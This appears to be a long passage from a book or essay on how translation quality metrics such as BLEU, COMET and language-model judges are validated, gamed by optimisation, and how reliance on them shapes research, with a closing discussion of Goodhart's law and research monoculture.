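WMT's 2024 metrics task gave a more practical answer. The organisers tested whether the MQM scores of each pair of systems differed significantly. They then fitted a curve that estimated, for any gap in BLEU, the probability of a significant difference in the human scores. From the curve they could read off the gap needed for 80 per cent confidence. They also calculated the gap that gave an 80 per cent chance of a significant result in a bootstrap test on BLEU itself:

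| Direction | Gap for a significant difference in BLEU | Gap for a significant difference in human scores |
|---|---|---|
| English–German | 0.97 | 5.4 |
| English–Spanish | 0.93 | 11 |
| Japanese–Chinese | 0.89 | 1.4 |

A gain of one BLEU point would usually pass the statistical test in all three directions. For English–German, though, the gain would have to exceed five points before one could be fairly confident that professional translators would find a clear difference. For English–Spanish, hardly any papers report a gain large enough for that confidence.

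These cut-offs are rough. To check them, the organisers left out one system at a time, recalculated the cut-off from the others, and counted how often it was right about the pairs it marked as clearly different. Depending on which system they left out, the share of correct predictions ranged from 0 to 100 per cent for English–Spanish, from 50 to 100 per cent for Japanese–Chinese, and from 67 to 100 per cent for English–German. The organisers named BLEU among seven metrics whose cut-offs were unreliable in this test.

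A likely reason for the extreme English–Spanish figure is that BLEU contained almost no information about which system was better. The organisers measured this with soft pairwise accuracy, which compares how confidently the metric and the human ratings favour one system over another. If the human ratings make it 95 per cent certain that one system is better and the metric makes it only 60 per cent certain, the metric loses 0.35 for that pair. A perfect metric scores 1. BLEU scored 0.74 for English–German and for Japanese–Chinese, but 0.51 for English–Spanish, the same as a dummy metric that used only the source text.

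Kocmi and three co-authors had estimated in the same year that BLEU agrees with human judges 80 per cent of the time when two systems differ by 2.34 BLEU points. Their figure is lower partly because they asked only whether BLEU and the judges preferred the same system, however slight the judges' preference. Many published gains were smaller than even 2.34 points.

Applying the cut-offs directly to older papers would be unfair. The cut-offs come from systems of 2024, which included large language models and differed widely in design, whereas many earlier papers compared two versions of one system, where BLEU is more trustworthy. The cut-offs also depend on how much text the annotators rated, because a larger human evaluation can detect smaller differences. Judges confirmed the 2.6-point gain of Language Weaver's grammar-based systems in 2006. A gain of one or two points could also be real,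 but the score alone was weak evidence for it.

### Why average accuracy is not enough

A metric that picks the better system in 90 per cent of pairs can still be wrong every time about one kind of system. Suppose 19 teams enter ordinary systems and a twentieth enters a new kind that is better than all the others. If BLEU ranks the 19 perfectly but puts the new system last, it gets 171 of the 190 pairs right, or 90 per cent. Researchers would conclude that the metric was reliable and that the new idea had failed.

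A larger test set doesn't correct this sort of error, because BLEU penalizes every sentence from the new system. Adding sentences only makes the wrong ranking more likely to be statistically significant.

von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak (2024), in *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics*, proposed a way to detect such favouritism. They compared a metric to a measuring stick that should not change length depending on what it measures. Their method has three steps:

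1. Using the translations of all systems together, they estimate what human score usually goes with each metric score.
2. They convert every system's metric scores into predicted human scores and take the average.
3. They subtract the system's real human average. A positive result means that the metric overrates the system, and a negative one means that it underrates it.

The gap between the most overrated and the most underrated system is the metric's system dependence.

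Their main example is XCOMET, a neural metric that had agreed best with human judges at WMT in 2023. On Chinese–English, it underrated the system that people liked best by 0.82 MQM points and overrated the one they liked least by 2.00. Its system dependence is the sum of the two, 2.82, which is large given that people scored the best system −2.10 on average and the worst −6.57. XCOMET ranked the worst system 12th, while people ranked it 15th. A translation that XCOMET scored 0.7 had an expected human score of −5.2 if it came from the best system and −10.2 if it came from the worst.

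The example doesn't measure BLEU's bias, but it shows that even a metric with a very good average record can be biased for or against particular systems. BLEU's scores for Systran and for back-translation seem to show the same problem. Such bias matters more for the direction of research than the overall error rate, because it counts against the same kind of idea each time someone tries it. Random errors lead a field to drop some good ideas of every kind, but other researchers may well rediscover them.

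### Work from 2026 on validating metrics

The choice of systems in a validation test also affects which metric appears best. Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, traced part of this effect to the balance between adequacy and fluency. The MQM score adds up both kinds of error, so the human ranking depends mostly on whichever kind varies more between the systems.

Suppose three systems average 1, 3 and 5 penalty points for adequacy, and 2, 1.5 and 1 for fluency. Their totals are 3, 4.5 and 6, so ranking them by total gives the same order as ranking them by adequacy. A metric that measured fluency perfectly but ignored meaning would pick the worse system in every pair. If the systems differed mainly in fluency, the same metric could outperform all other metrics.

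Shayegh and Kazemi express this balance as a number between 0 and 1:

β = variance of adequacy scores / (variance of adequacy scores + variance of fluency scores)

In the example, β is 0.94. They found that the balance differs a lot between WMT's data sets, which contain only a small and changing selection of systems. To correct for this, they choose a value of β and weight the systems so that the data match it, while keeping the weights as equal as possible. A hospital might choose a high value, because a fluent mistranslation could be dangerous. The method can't determine which balance is right in general, but it makes explicit a choice that had depended on which teams happened to enter.

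Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, questioned whether a metric should replace human judges at all. In their method, people rate some of the translations, the metric scores all of them, and the human ratings are used to correct the metric. In its simplest form:

estimated lead = metric's lead on the unrated sentences + (human lead − metric's lead) on the rated sentences

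Suppose system A leads system B by three points on a metric across 1,800 sentences that people haven't rated. On another 200 sentences, A leads by four points on the metric but by only one in human ratings. The metric overstates A's lead by three points on those 200 sentences, so the corrected estimate is 3 + (1 − 4) = 0. The full method also adjusts how much weight the metric gets, so that a poor metric has little influence.

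Gao and colleagues rank metrics by how much human work they save. When there are many unrated sentences, the share of ratings saved in comparing two systems is roughly the square of the correlation between the metric's and the human raters' score differences on each sentence. A correlation of 0.5 would save about a quarter of the ratings. The method worked on six WMT data sets, and its estimate is correct on average even if the metric is biased against one of the systems. A research group with an unusual system could therefore use BLEU without being penalised for the system's wording, but it would still have to pay people to rate some of the translations.

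## The learned metrics that followed BLEU

Researchers at the translation company Unbabel introduced COMET in 2020. It is a learned metric, meaning that it was trained on human ratings to score translations, and it clearly outperformed BLEU in Microsoft's comparisons. Learned metrics corrected some of BLEU's worst faults, but developers soon used them to build as well as judge translation systems, which made a high score weaker evidence that people would like the translations.

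### How COMET scores a translation

COMET works from three texts: the source sentence, the machine translation and a reference translation.

1. A large neural network, which has already learned from ordinary text in about a hundred languages, turns each text into a list of about a thousand numbers. Texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists, even in different languages.
2. The program compares the translation's list with the other two by subtracting and multiplying them number by number.
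3. A smaller network turns the results into a single score.

If s, h and r are the lists for the source, the machine translation and the reference, the smaller network receives:

h, r, h × s, h × r, |h − s|, |h − r|

An example with two invented numbers per text shows why this helps. Suppose the reference "appeared calm" becomes (0.8, 0.3), the paraphrase "looked relaxed" becomes (0.7, 0.4), and the mistake "looked angry" becomes (0.1, 0.9). The paraphrase differs from the reference by (0.1, 0.1) and the mistake by (0.7, 0.6), so the smaller network can distinguish them. BLEU gives both the same score because neither shares a word with the reference.

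COMET's developers trained it on translations that people had rated, many of them at WMT. The network predicts a rating for each translation, and training adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the average squared error:

error = mean of (predicted rating − human rating)²

If people rated a translation 0.9 and the network predicted 0.6, the squared error is 0.09. By reducing this error over many examples, the network learns which mistakes matter to people. BLEU treats a missing "not" much like a missing "the", but people usually rate the first as a far worse mistake. Comparing the translation with the source also helps when the reference is oddly worded.

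Other learned metrics vary this design. BLEURT compares the translation only with the reference. XCOMET also marks the errors it finds. Google's MetricX predicts an error score, so lower is better. CometKiwi needs no reference, so it is useful for texts that nobody has translated by hand. Since 2023, researchers have also prompted large language models to find errors and score translations, often with a set of prompts called GEMBA.

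A learned metric is trained on ratings of translations from earlier systems, and those ratings cover only some languages. Its scores are therefore least reliable for translations unlike the ones it was trained on. Developers who search for high-scoring translations are likely to encounter such unfamiliar ones.

### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Decoding is the step in which a translation system chooses its output. Usually the system searches for a translation to which it assigns a high probability. In minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, it produces many candidates and scores each one with a metric, using all the others as reference translations. It outputs the candidate with the highest average score.

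Take the French sentence "Le directeur a quitté la réunion en colère", and suppose the system produces three candidates:

- A: "The director left the meeting angry"
- B: "The director walked out of the meeting angrily"
- C: "The director left the angry meeting"

A learned metric might give these scores, which are invented:

| Candidate | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
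| A | – | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.90 | – | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.62 | – | 0.66 |

The system outputs A. It rejects C because C's mistake appears in no other candidate, while the director is the angry one in both A and B. The method relies on the tendency of candidates to share the right meaning but make different mistakes. If most of them contain the same mistake, the system will choose a wrong translation.

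The choice of metric also matters, because A and C consist of the same six words. A metric that only counted shared words would score them equally and couldn't rule out the angry meeting.

In 2022, Markus Freitag and three colleagues at Google used BLEURT to choose among a system's candidate translations. Professional translators rated the chosen translations significantly better than the system's ordinary output, but the chosen translations had a lower BLEU score. The system had also given them a much lower probability than its usual output. As with back-translation, researchers who relied on BLEU would have concluded that the method made translation worse.

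### When one metric chooses and judges

If a system uses a metric to choose its output, its score on that metric will rise whether or not the translations improve. Many researchers therefore used a different metric to judge the output. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, tested whether the second metric's scores could be trusted.

They had Google's language model Gemini 1.0 Pro produce 128 candidates per sentence in 14 translation directions, from English–German to English–Igbo. With that many candidates, MBR decoding needs about 16,000 comparisons for every sentence. The researchers chose translations with one metric at a time, then scored the results with all the others. For comparison they used greedy decoding, in which the model takes the most probable next piece of text at each step. These are some of the average scores:

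| Metric used to choose | MetricX (lower is better) | XCOMET | COMET | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy) | 1.58 | 82.3 | 85.2 | 57.2 | 26.4 |
| MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 84.9 | 50.3 | 18.1 |
| XCOMET | 1.25 | 89.9 | 85.0 | 50.4 | 18.5 |
| COMET | 1.40 | 84.7 | 87.4 | 55.3 | 23.2 |
| BLEU (by sentence) | 1.61 | 82.2 | 85.2 | 57.0 | 27.1 |

Each metric gave its best score to the translations the researchers had chosen with it. Choosing with MetricX cut the MetricX error score by more than half and lowered BLEU by almost a third. It also raised XCOMET by more than three points, so a team that checked its MetricX choices with XCOMET would have thought it had independent confirmation.

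Annotators then marked errors in translations of 400 passages in each of six directions, including English into Hausa, Swahili, Malayalam and Hindi. The same person judged every version of a passage, so a strict annotator affected all the systems equally. Choosing translations with a single metric was no better than greedy decoding. Kovacs and colleagues suggested that this might favour fluent but inaccurate translations.

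This seems to conflict with the 2022 result and with other studies in which people preferred translations chosen by a metric. The difference may come from the baseline, which was the ordinary output of a conventional neural system in 2022 and of a large language model in 2024. The large language model may have left less for the metric to improve. This is only a guess, because the two experiments also used different metrics and languages.

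The researchers had more success when they used several metrics together to choose a translation. In their simplest method, every metric ranks the 128 candidates and the system outputs the one with the best average rank. If three metrics place one candidate 1st, 2nd and 30th, and another 5th, 6th and 4th, the averages are 11 and 5, so the second candidate wins. A translation that scores well only because of a weakness in one metric is unlikely to win this way.

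The combination of metrics whose translations annotators rated highest was significantly better than greedy decoding. It included BLEU, chrF and neural metrics, all with licences that permit commercial use. Overlap metrics such as BLEU and chrF are less accurate on their own, but they probably help here because they make different mistakes from the neural metrics.

### Errors that metrics share

In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) coined the term "metric interference" for using the same or related metrics to build and judge a system. Several of them worked at Unbabel, which developed COMET. They argue that a second metric offers little protection, because neural metrics have similar designs and are trained on similar data.

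The reason is easier to see if we split a metric's score into parts:

score = real quality + error shared with other metrics + the metric's own error

Here are two translations with invented values:

| Translation | Real quality | Shared error | Own error, metric 1 | Own error, metric 2 | Score, metric 1 | Score, metric 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0 | +1 | −1 | 81 | 79 |
| B | 78 | +5 | +2 | 0 | 85 | 83 |

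A system that uses metric 1 to choose a translation outputs B, the worse one. Metric 2 also scores B higher because it makes the same error. With 128 candidates, the system has many more chances to find a translation that both metrics overrate.

Interference can begin before a system translates anything. Developers often have more training text than they need and use a metric to keep the best of it. Pombal and colleagues took a pool of 10 million sentence pairs and trained versions of a small language model, Gemma 2B, on 80,000 of them. They chose the pairs at random for one version and with a metric for each of the others. For English–Chinese, the results were these:

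| Training text chosen by | BLEU | CometKiwi | XCOMET, no reference | MetricX, no reference (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 21.7 | 67.8 | 69.5 | 3.93 |
| CometKiwi | 26.2 | 73.0 | 73.2 | 2.59 |
| XCOMET | 24.2 | 68.5 | 74.8 | 3.30 |
| MetricX | 23.1 | 72.1 | 73.8 | 2.44 |

All three filters raised BLEU as well as the neural scores, so they probably improved the translations. But the neural metrics can't show which filter is best, since each gives its top score to the model trained on the text that metric selected.

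MBR decoding had a stronger effect. The researchers applied it to 20 candidate translations per sentence from the Tower model. Using COMET to choose among them raised the English–Chinese COMET score from 87.2 to 88.4 but lowered BLEU from 44.5 to 40.2. Normally, a COMET gain of that size would mean that people preferred the new system more than 90 per cent of the time.

For about a third of the sentences, the COMET score rose while the chrF score fell. Where chrF stayed the same, COMET still rose by almost two points on average. COMET might have been detecting improvements that chrF misses, so the researchers also compared its scores with human ratings of English–Chinese translations from WMT 2024. COMET's scores were distorted in the same way relative to those ratings.

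Language models used as judges had the same problem. When one such model, Prometheus, was used to choose the Chinese–English translations, its own score rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.6 to 80.8 and chrF from 49.8 to 47.0.

Pombal and colleagues proposed a correction, MintAdjust, which replaces a system's score on a suspect metric with one predicted from its scores on other metrics. The predictions come from a program trained on the scores of systems that did not use the suspect metric. Suppose translations with a BLEURT score of 73 and a chrF score of 43 normally have a COMET score of 87. If a system tuned to COMET has the same BLEURT and chrF scores but a COMET score of 88.4, MintAdjust replaces the 88.4 with 87.

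On the WMT 2024 data, MintAdjust ranked systems and individual translations more accurately than leading metrics in most language pairs. It needs no human ratings, but it requires knowing which metric a team used and having output from systems that didn't use it. It also can't remove an error that all the other metrics share, because that error is part of the prediction.

### The automatic and human rankings of WMT25

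In August 2025, WMT's organisers circulated an automatic ranking of that year's translation systems. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) rightly warned that this ranking might favour systems that had used metrics to choose their output, and said that the human ranking would replace it.

Tencent's Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in all but one language pair. Its developers had trained it by reinforcement learning, as Google had tried with GLEU in 2016, but the reward came from XCOMET and a large language model acting as a judge. This kind of interference changes the network's weights, so it affects every translation the system produces, even if the system uses no metric when translating.

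The ranking was based on AutoRank, which combines several metrics. Their scales differ, so the organisers first convert the scores to a common scale. They average each system's converted scores and then stretch the averages so that the best system gets 1 and the worst gets a number equal to the number of systems. If N is the number of systems, the last step is:

AutoRank = 1 + (N − 1) × (best average − system's average) / (best average − worst average)

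Suppose 21 systems have averages between 1.5 and −2.5. A system with an average of 0.5 gets 1 + 20 × 1/4, or 6.

Averaging metrics helps against the peculiarities of one metric, but not against errors that the metrics share. For the invented translations A and B, averaging the two metrics gives A 80 and B 84, so the worse translation still scores higher. In 2025 AutoRank also included XCOMET and language-model judges. Tencent had used the same kinds of measure as rewards, so its system had an advantage because it was trained to score well on two parts of the average.

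Professional annotators judged the systems in about half of the 30 language pairs. The annotators rated Shy-hunyuan-MT considerably lower than the best systems, according to Kocmi and colleagues, who organised the task. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model, won in 14 pairs.

Shy-hunyuan-MT was still a good system. It was the strongest entry in WMT's separate category for smaller, publicly released models, reaching the top group in 10 language pairs. Training on learned metrics may well have contributed to that. The human ranking shows that the automatic scores exaggerated the system's quality, but measuring how much the metric-based rewards improved it would require comparing it with a version trained without them.

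Learned metrics also influenced that competition in less visible ways. The organisers supplied CometKiwi scores for most of the training texts they recommended, which made it easy for teams to filter them as Pombal and colleagues had done. To make the test harder, they selected news, speech and social-media texts using a neural network that predicts translation quality from the source text alone. They checked the selection by hand for garbled text, but a hard document that the network wrongly scored as easy would have been left out.

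The human references were another weakness. In nine of 15 language pairs, they fell outside the top group because annotators rated at least one machine translation system clearly above the human translator. A metric that rewards closeness to the reference can then penalise a system for producing a better translation.

### Human evaluation at WMT26

WMT (2026) announced that for its October 2026 conference in Budapest, people would evaluate every system except obviously broken ones, and there would be no preliminary automatic ranking. The organisers said they would stop using automatic scores to drop weak systems before the human evaluation. That practice had put unusual systems at risk, because a system with an unfairly low score could be dropped before anyone read its translations.

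Collecting ratings for 23 language pairs required a cheaper method. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which an annotator sees several translations of the same document together, marks major and minor errors in each, and then gives each a score from 0 to 100 per cent.

When annotators see the translations together, much of the effect of their differing strictness disappears. Suppose a strict annotator would give system A 70 and system B 65, while a lenient one would give them 85 and 80. If the strict annotator rates only A and the lenient one only B, B appears to lead by ten points. If either annotator rates both systems, A leads by five. Zouhar and colleagues tested the method on English–Japanese translations from 12 models and found that it took less time and produced less noisy ratings than judging translations separately.

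The organisers evidently went ahead with the plan, as the conference programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists their findings paper on translation systems with the subtitle "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale". "Dynamic" means choosing which translations to show annotators as the evaluation goes along, so that a limited number of ratings can cover all the systems.

A second findings paper, by Alon Lavie and colleagues, compared automatic evaluators with the human ratings. Its subtitle, "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators", gives one main result. Tencent's report on its newest translation models, *Hy-MT3* (2026), reproduces scores from that paper for eight translation directions:

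| Evaluator | Agreement on passages | Agreement on systems | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, as a judge | 0.736 | 0.924 | 0.830 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, as a judge | 0.735 | 0.920 | 0.828 |
| chrF | 0.601 | 0.890 | 0.746 |
| COMET, 2022 version | 0.610 | 0.862 | 0.736 |
| spBLEU | 0.566 | 0.885 | 0.725 |
| XCOMET, largest version | 0.540 | 0.822 | 0.681 |

The first column shows how closely differences in an evaluator's scores follow differences in human scores for the same passage. The second shows soft pairwise accuracy, on which BLEU did badly for English–Spanish in 2024. spBLEU is a version of BLEU that splits words into smaller pieces.

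The language-model judges did best by a wide margin. Surprisingly, chrF and even a form of BLEU ranked systems more accurately than COMET or XCOMET. Five years earlier, COMET had far outperformed both overlap metrics in Microsoft's tests.

Interference could explain this, since many developers now train on learned metrics and few train on chrF. The passages were also much longer than the single sentences in COMET's training data. The organisers had also encouraged translators to produce references by correcting machine output, which may have changed how well overlap with a reference measures quality. The scores don't distinguish between these explanations, but they do show that a metric's accuracy in 2021 is a poor guide to its accuracy with the systems of 2026.

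### Language models as judges and targets

Developers are already using language-model judges in the ways that made COMET unreliable. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes the University of Amsterdam's entry, in which a language model wrote a series of candidate translations for each passage. Language models then compared the candidates in pairs, as in a round-robin tournament, to choose the output. If similar judges had ranked the competing systems, this entry would have had an advantage whether or not people preferred its translations.

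The Canadian company Cohere was more cautious in the competition. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cohere submitted its system without MBR decoding or similar techniques. But Cohere did use a language model's scores as the reward in one stage of training, and language-model judges to help select much of the training data. The paper discloses that its lead author, Tom Kocmi, was also one of WMT's organisers.

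The paper also compares Cohere's system with Google Translate in two ways, with very different results. On the WMT26 test, GEMBA scores Cohere's system 83.6 and Google Translate 68.2. On an older test, XCOMET scores them 80.6 and 80.8. The newer test includes instructions about things like tone and terminology that an ordinary translation service may not follow. Still, a buyer who saw only one comparison could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

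Judges may also favour models related to them, as several studies cited by Pombal and colleagues have found. Tencent's results fit that pattern. Its new evaluation method, TransRubric, averages the scores of two judges, one of which is DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. That model came first among those Tencent tested with extended reasoning, with 94.1 points to the runner-up's 92.1. When a judge from OpenAI scored the same translations, DeepSeek's model came fourth. The two methods also use different instructions, so this doesn't prove favouritism, but it is a good reason to choose judges unrelated to the systems they score.

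*Hy-MT3* presents TransRubric as more stable than human annotators. When ten people scored the same translation, their scores had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points, compared with 3.3 for ten runs of the program. But this compares ten different people with one program run ten times, and a program can give consistent scores that are still biased.

TransRubric chose the translation that experts preferred in 59.9 per cent of 651 pairs, which was better than seven of the ten annotators. Single passages are much harder to rank than whole systems, and the annotators averaged only 54.7 per cent. A language model can therefore be as useful as one person for everyday checks, but that doesn't make it safe to use as both the training reward and the final judge.

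### Languages with few human ratings

All of these methods are least dependable for languages such as Maasai, spoken in Kenya and Tanzania. WMT25 included English–Maasai for the first time. Learned metrics have no proven record for this language pair, so the organisers used chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts matching words and word pairs. It needs only a reference translation, but it has the usual weaknesses of overlap metrics.

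One solution is to train a metric for a particular group of languages. Kovacs and colleagues used AfriCOMET for African languages and IndicCOMET for Indian ones. People still have to rate translations in those languages before such a metric can be trained.

Language-model judges don't remove the difficulty. When Cohere trained its system with a judge's scores as the reward, the translations became more accurate in some respects but worse in a few languages with little training data. The researchers blamed the judge's weakness in those languages and added another round of training to fix the problem. The average score across 14 languages had hardly moved, from 80.1 to 80.0, so the average alone would not have revealed the decline.

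WMT26 added Ladin, Ligurian and Northern Sámi, three languages with few speakers. One entry was a Northern Sámi system from Apertium, a long-running rule-based translation project. The system's developer built it by combining existing dictionaries and translation rules. Under the new policy, a low automatic score alone no longer excluded such a system from human evaluation.

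## How a single metric changes a field

In all these cases researchers relied on scores that only partly matched what readers wanted from a translation, but the harm varied widely. Tuning a dozen weights to BLEU probably improved translations on the whole. But a buyer who chose a Japanese patent system by BLEU would have passed over the one that readers understood best. The harm depended in large part on how people used the score and which systems they compared.

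### Selection, optimisation, bias and lock-in

Selection happens when researchers try several ideas, keep those that raise the score and drop the others. The best evidence of this is Microsoft's account of dropping models whose BLEU score fell. Research on translating pronouns also risked being dropped for not raising the score.

When developers optimise a system to raise its score, the harm depends on how much they can change. MERT adjusted only a few weights, so it could do little damage. Smith and colleagues let a program rewrite whole documents, and it produced scrambled sentences. Choosing among 128 candidate translations, or training a network on XCOMET's scores, falls between the two. The output remained usable, but its scores rose more than its quality did.

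A metric can also be biased against one kind of system. BLEU underrated rule-based translation from Japanese and systems trained with back-translation, but BLEU scores mostly reflected the advantage of neural systems over phrase-based ones. This was partly because the neural systems' wording was closer to the references. The size of the improvement isn't a full explanation, because BLEU underrated the best rule-based system for Japanese even though it was also far better than its statistical rivals.

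A field can get locked in to a metric. Researchers kept reporting BLEU so that their results would be comparable, even though better alternatives such as chrF were free. Lock-in makes the other problems last longer. Critics described BLEU's bias in 2006, and the field might have acted on their warning within a few years if changing its metric had been easy.

| Case | What it shows best | Main reason for caution |
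|---|---|---|
| Rule-based translation | Bias | Cost and slow progress also explain its decline |
| Tuning with MERT | Optimisation | Tuning probably helped readers overall |
| Pronouns and context | Risk from selection | Early methods often failed human checks too |
| Back-translation | Bias | Researchers adopted it anyway |
| Microsoft's rejected models | Selection | Nobody has had people rate those models |
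| Systems built with learned metrics | Optimisation | Some of the improvement was probably real |
| Slow adoption of chrF | Lock-in | Researchers also valued BLEU's long record |

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the usual name for what goes wrong when people aim at a measure. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart said that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. The best-known version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits this wording to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to Marilyn Strathern.

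From 2007 to 2012, developers worked to raise their BLEU scores, and human ratings rose too. The popular version of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is therefore too strong for BLEU if taken literally. It is more useful to ask how a measure fails and under what conditions. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four forms of the law, and translation research offers an example of nearly all of them.

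- Regressional: a metric combines real quality with error, so the highest score usually belongs to something that is both good and lucky. This happens with every imperfect metric. Picking the highest score may still be the best available policy, but the winner is probably not as good as its score implies.
- Extremal: a relationship that holds for ordinary scores breaks down at very high ones. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. Researchers had checked BLEU on the output of finished systems, which told them little about the scrambled text that Smith and colleagues produced.
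- Causal: someone raises the metric by a route that bypasses the goal, like a teacher who changes students' grades. Changing how a program splits the text before scoring can do the same for BLEU.
- Adversarial: people with goals of their own respond to the metric. The closely related Campbell's law holds that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more others will try to corrupt it.

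The adversarial form includes outright manipulation. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites an interview in which Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said that the company's Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". The team had used different models for different tests. Nobody seems to have documented anything similar for BLEU. But honest authors respond to incentives too, and when they tune their systems to BLEU because reviewers ask for it, the score becomes less informative.

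### A model of choosing ideas by score

A simple model shows how much a group can lose by trusting an imperfect metric. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are not estimates for BLEU. Suppose a group has 20 independent ideas for improving its system. Each has a true gain, which readers would notice, and a gain on the metric. Both follow a normal distribution, standardised so that the average idea scores 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The correlation between them is 0.5, so:

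metric gain = 0.5 × true gain + √0.75 × error

The error is also standardised and is independent of the true gain. The highest of 20 draws from such a distribution averages 1.87, so the best-scoring idea gains about 1.87 on the metric. Its expected true gain is 0.5 × 1.87, or 0.93.

The metric is worth using, since an idea picked at random would gain 0 on average. But a group that knew the true gains would have picked an idea that gained 1.87, twice the true gain of the idea that scored highest on the metric. A paper that reported the top-scoring idea's metric gain as its real improvement would also overstate that improvement by a factor of two.

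Now suppose the group averages two such metrics whose errors are independent of each other. The errors partly cancel. The average has a variance of 0.25 + 0.75/2 = 0.625, and its correlation with the true gain is:

0.5 / √0.625 = 0.63

The idea that scores best on this average has an expected true gain of 0.63 × 1.87, or about 1.18. That is a quarter more than the expected gain from using one metric, and the only extra work is running a second program.

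Trying more ideas also increases the true gain, although the metric overstates it by a larger absolute amount. With 1,000 ideas, the one that scores best on a single metric gains about 3.24 on that metric and 1.62 in true quality.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the outcome of optimizing a metric depends on how often the metric is wrong by a huge amount. If very large errors are common enough, optimizing the metric further can become useless, which they call the weak form of Goodhart's law, or harmful, which they call the strong form.

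Suppose we change the model so that one idea in a thousand has a quirk that adds 10 to its metric score, whatever its quality. Among 20 ideas, the chance that any has the quirk is only 2 per cent, and the winner's expected true gain is still about 0.92. Among 5,000, the chance is over 99 per cent, so the winner is almost certainly one of the few with the quirk. Its expected true gain is only about 0.55, so a group that searches 250 times as many ideas ends up, on average, with a worse one. A program that tries millions of changes to a translation, or a network that trains on a metric for weeks, is much more likely to find such quirks than a researcher comparing a few finished systems.

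A metric can also be biased against unusual wording. Suppose an unusual idea has a true gain of 1.87, as good as the best of the 20. It would score 0.93 on average. A one-point penalty for unusual wording would lower that to −0.07, making the idea look slightly worse than average.

### Errors that a whole field shares

Averaging two metrics helped because their errors were independent. If both metrics compare a translation with the same reference, or learned from similar ratings, they will often make the same mistake. Let c be the correlation between the errors of any two metrics, and n the number of metrics in the average. Its correlation with the true gain is then:

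0.5 / √(0.25 + 0.75 × (c + (1 − c)/n))

Multiplying by 1.87 gives the expected true gain of the idea with the highest average:

| Metrics averaged | Independent errors (c = 0) | c = 0.5 | c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 1.18 | 1.04 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 1.48 | 1.12 | 1.00 |
| Unlimited | 1.87 | 1.18 | 1.01 |

Averaging several metrics does not remove the errors they all share. When the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging any number of metrics does no better than averaging two with independent errors. At 0.8, adding metrics hardly helps. This matters in practice because the metrics that Mathur and colleagues tested shared many errors.

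Having more research groups normally protects good ideas, because one group may accept what another wrongly rejects. Much of that protection disappears when they all judge by the same metric, since they can then make the same mistakes. Suppose five groups try the same good idea, and each has a one-in-four chance of wrongly rejecting it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five reject it is (1/4)⁵, or about one in a thousand. If all five use the same metric and it underrates the idea for the same reason each time, the chance is one in four.

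A shared score can also encourage groups to settle on the same approach too soon. In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) simulated research teams that could take advice from AI tools. Each team's strategy was a list of yes-or-no choices, and the value of one choice could depend on several others. A team either changed one choice at a time, keeping the change if the result improved, or copied a more successful neighbour. When the tools gave every team the same advice, the teams usually converged too early and did worse in the long run. The advice helped only if the problem split into fairly separate parts and the teams didn't rely on it too much. More copying between neighbours brought faster gains at first but less exploration later.

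The simulation concerns advice rather than metrics, so it is only an analogy, but it points to a problem that would remain even if BLEU were perfect. Suppose a system scores 10. It scores 9 with change A alone, 9 with change B alone and 14 with both. A group that keeps only changes that help immediately will never reach 14. Carpuat and Wu's work on word senses was a little like this. They got a gain only after changing both how the component chose words and how the translation system used its choices.

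### Benchmarking and the monoculture in AI

In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) similarly argue that judging research by benchmarks helped turn AI research as a whole into a monoculture, in which nearly everyone builds ever-larger neural networks. A benchmark is a shared task with fixed data and a score. The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where growing a single crop can be very productive but leaves little variety.

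The researchers interviewed 45 people, including officials who had introduced the American government's evaluations, and read archives going back to the 1950s. They also counted how often each of five approaches to AI came up in 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018. The papers came from 14 leading venues, four of which specialise in language processing.

Early AI researchers belonged to rival schools that couldn't agree on what made a theory good. Some wanted programs to resemble the brain, and others wanted formal logic. Benchmarks let them avoid the dispute by comparing programs only on the accuracy of their predictions. For about 25 years, the field used benchmarks while pursuing a variety of methods, and decision trees, Bayesian networks, support vector machines and neural networks all had periods of popularity. Researchers also used other standards. Many papers, for instance,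 plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, which gave credit to methods that needed little data.

In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet won by a wide margin in a contest to recognise objects in photographs from the ImageNet collection. The number of papers on neural networks then rose sharply, while the number on other approaches stayed about the same even though the field was growing fast. Tables showing only accuracy largely replaced the older plots.

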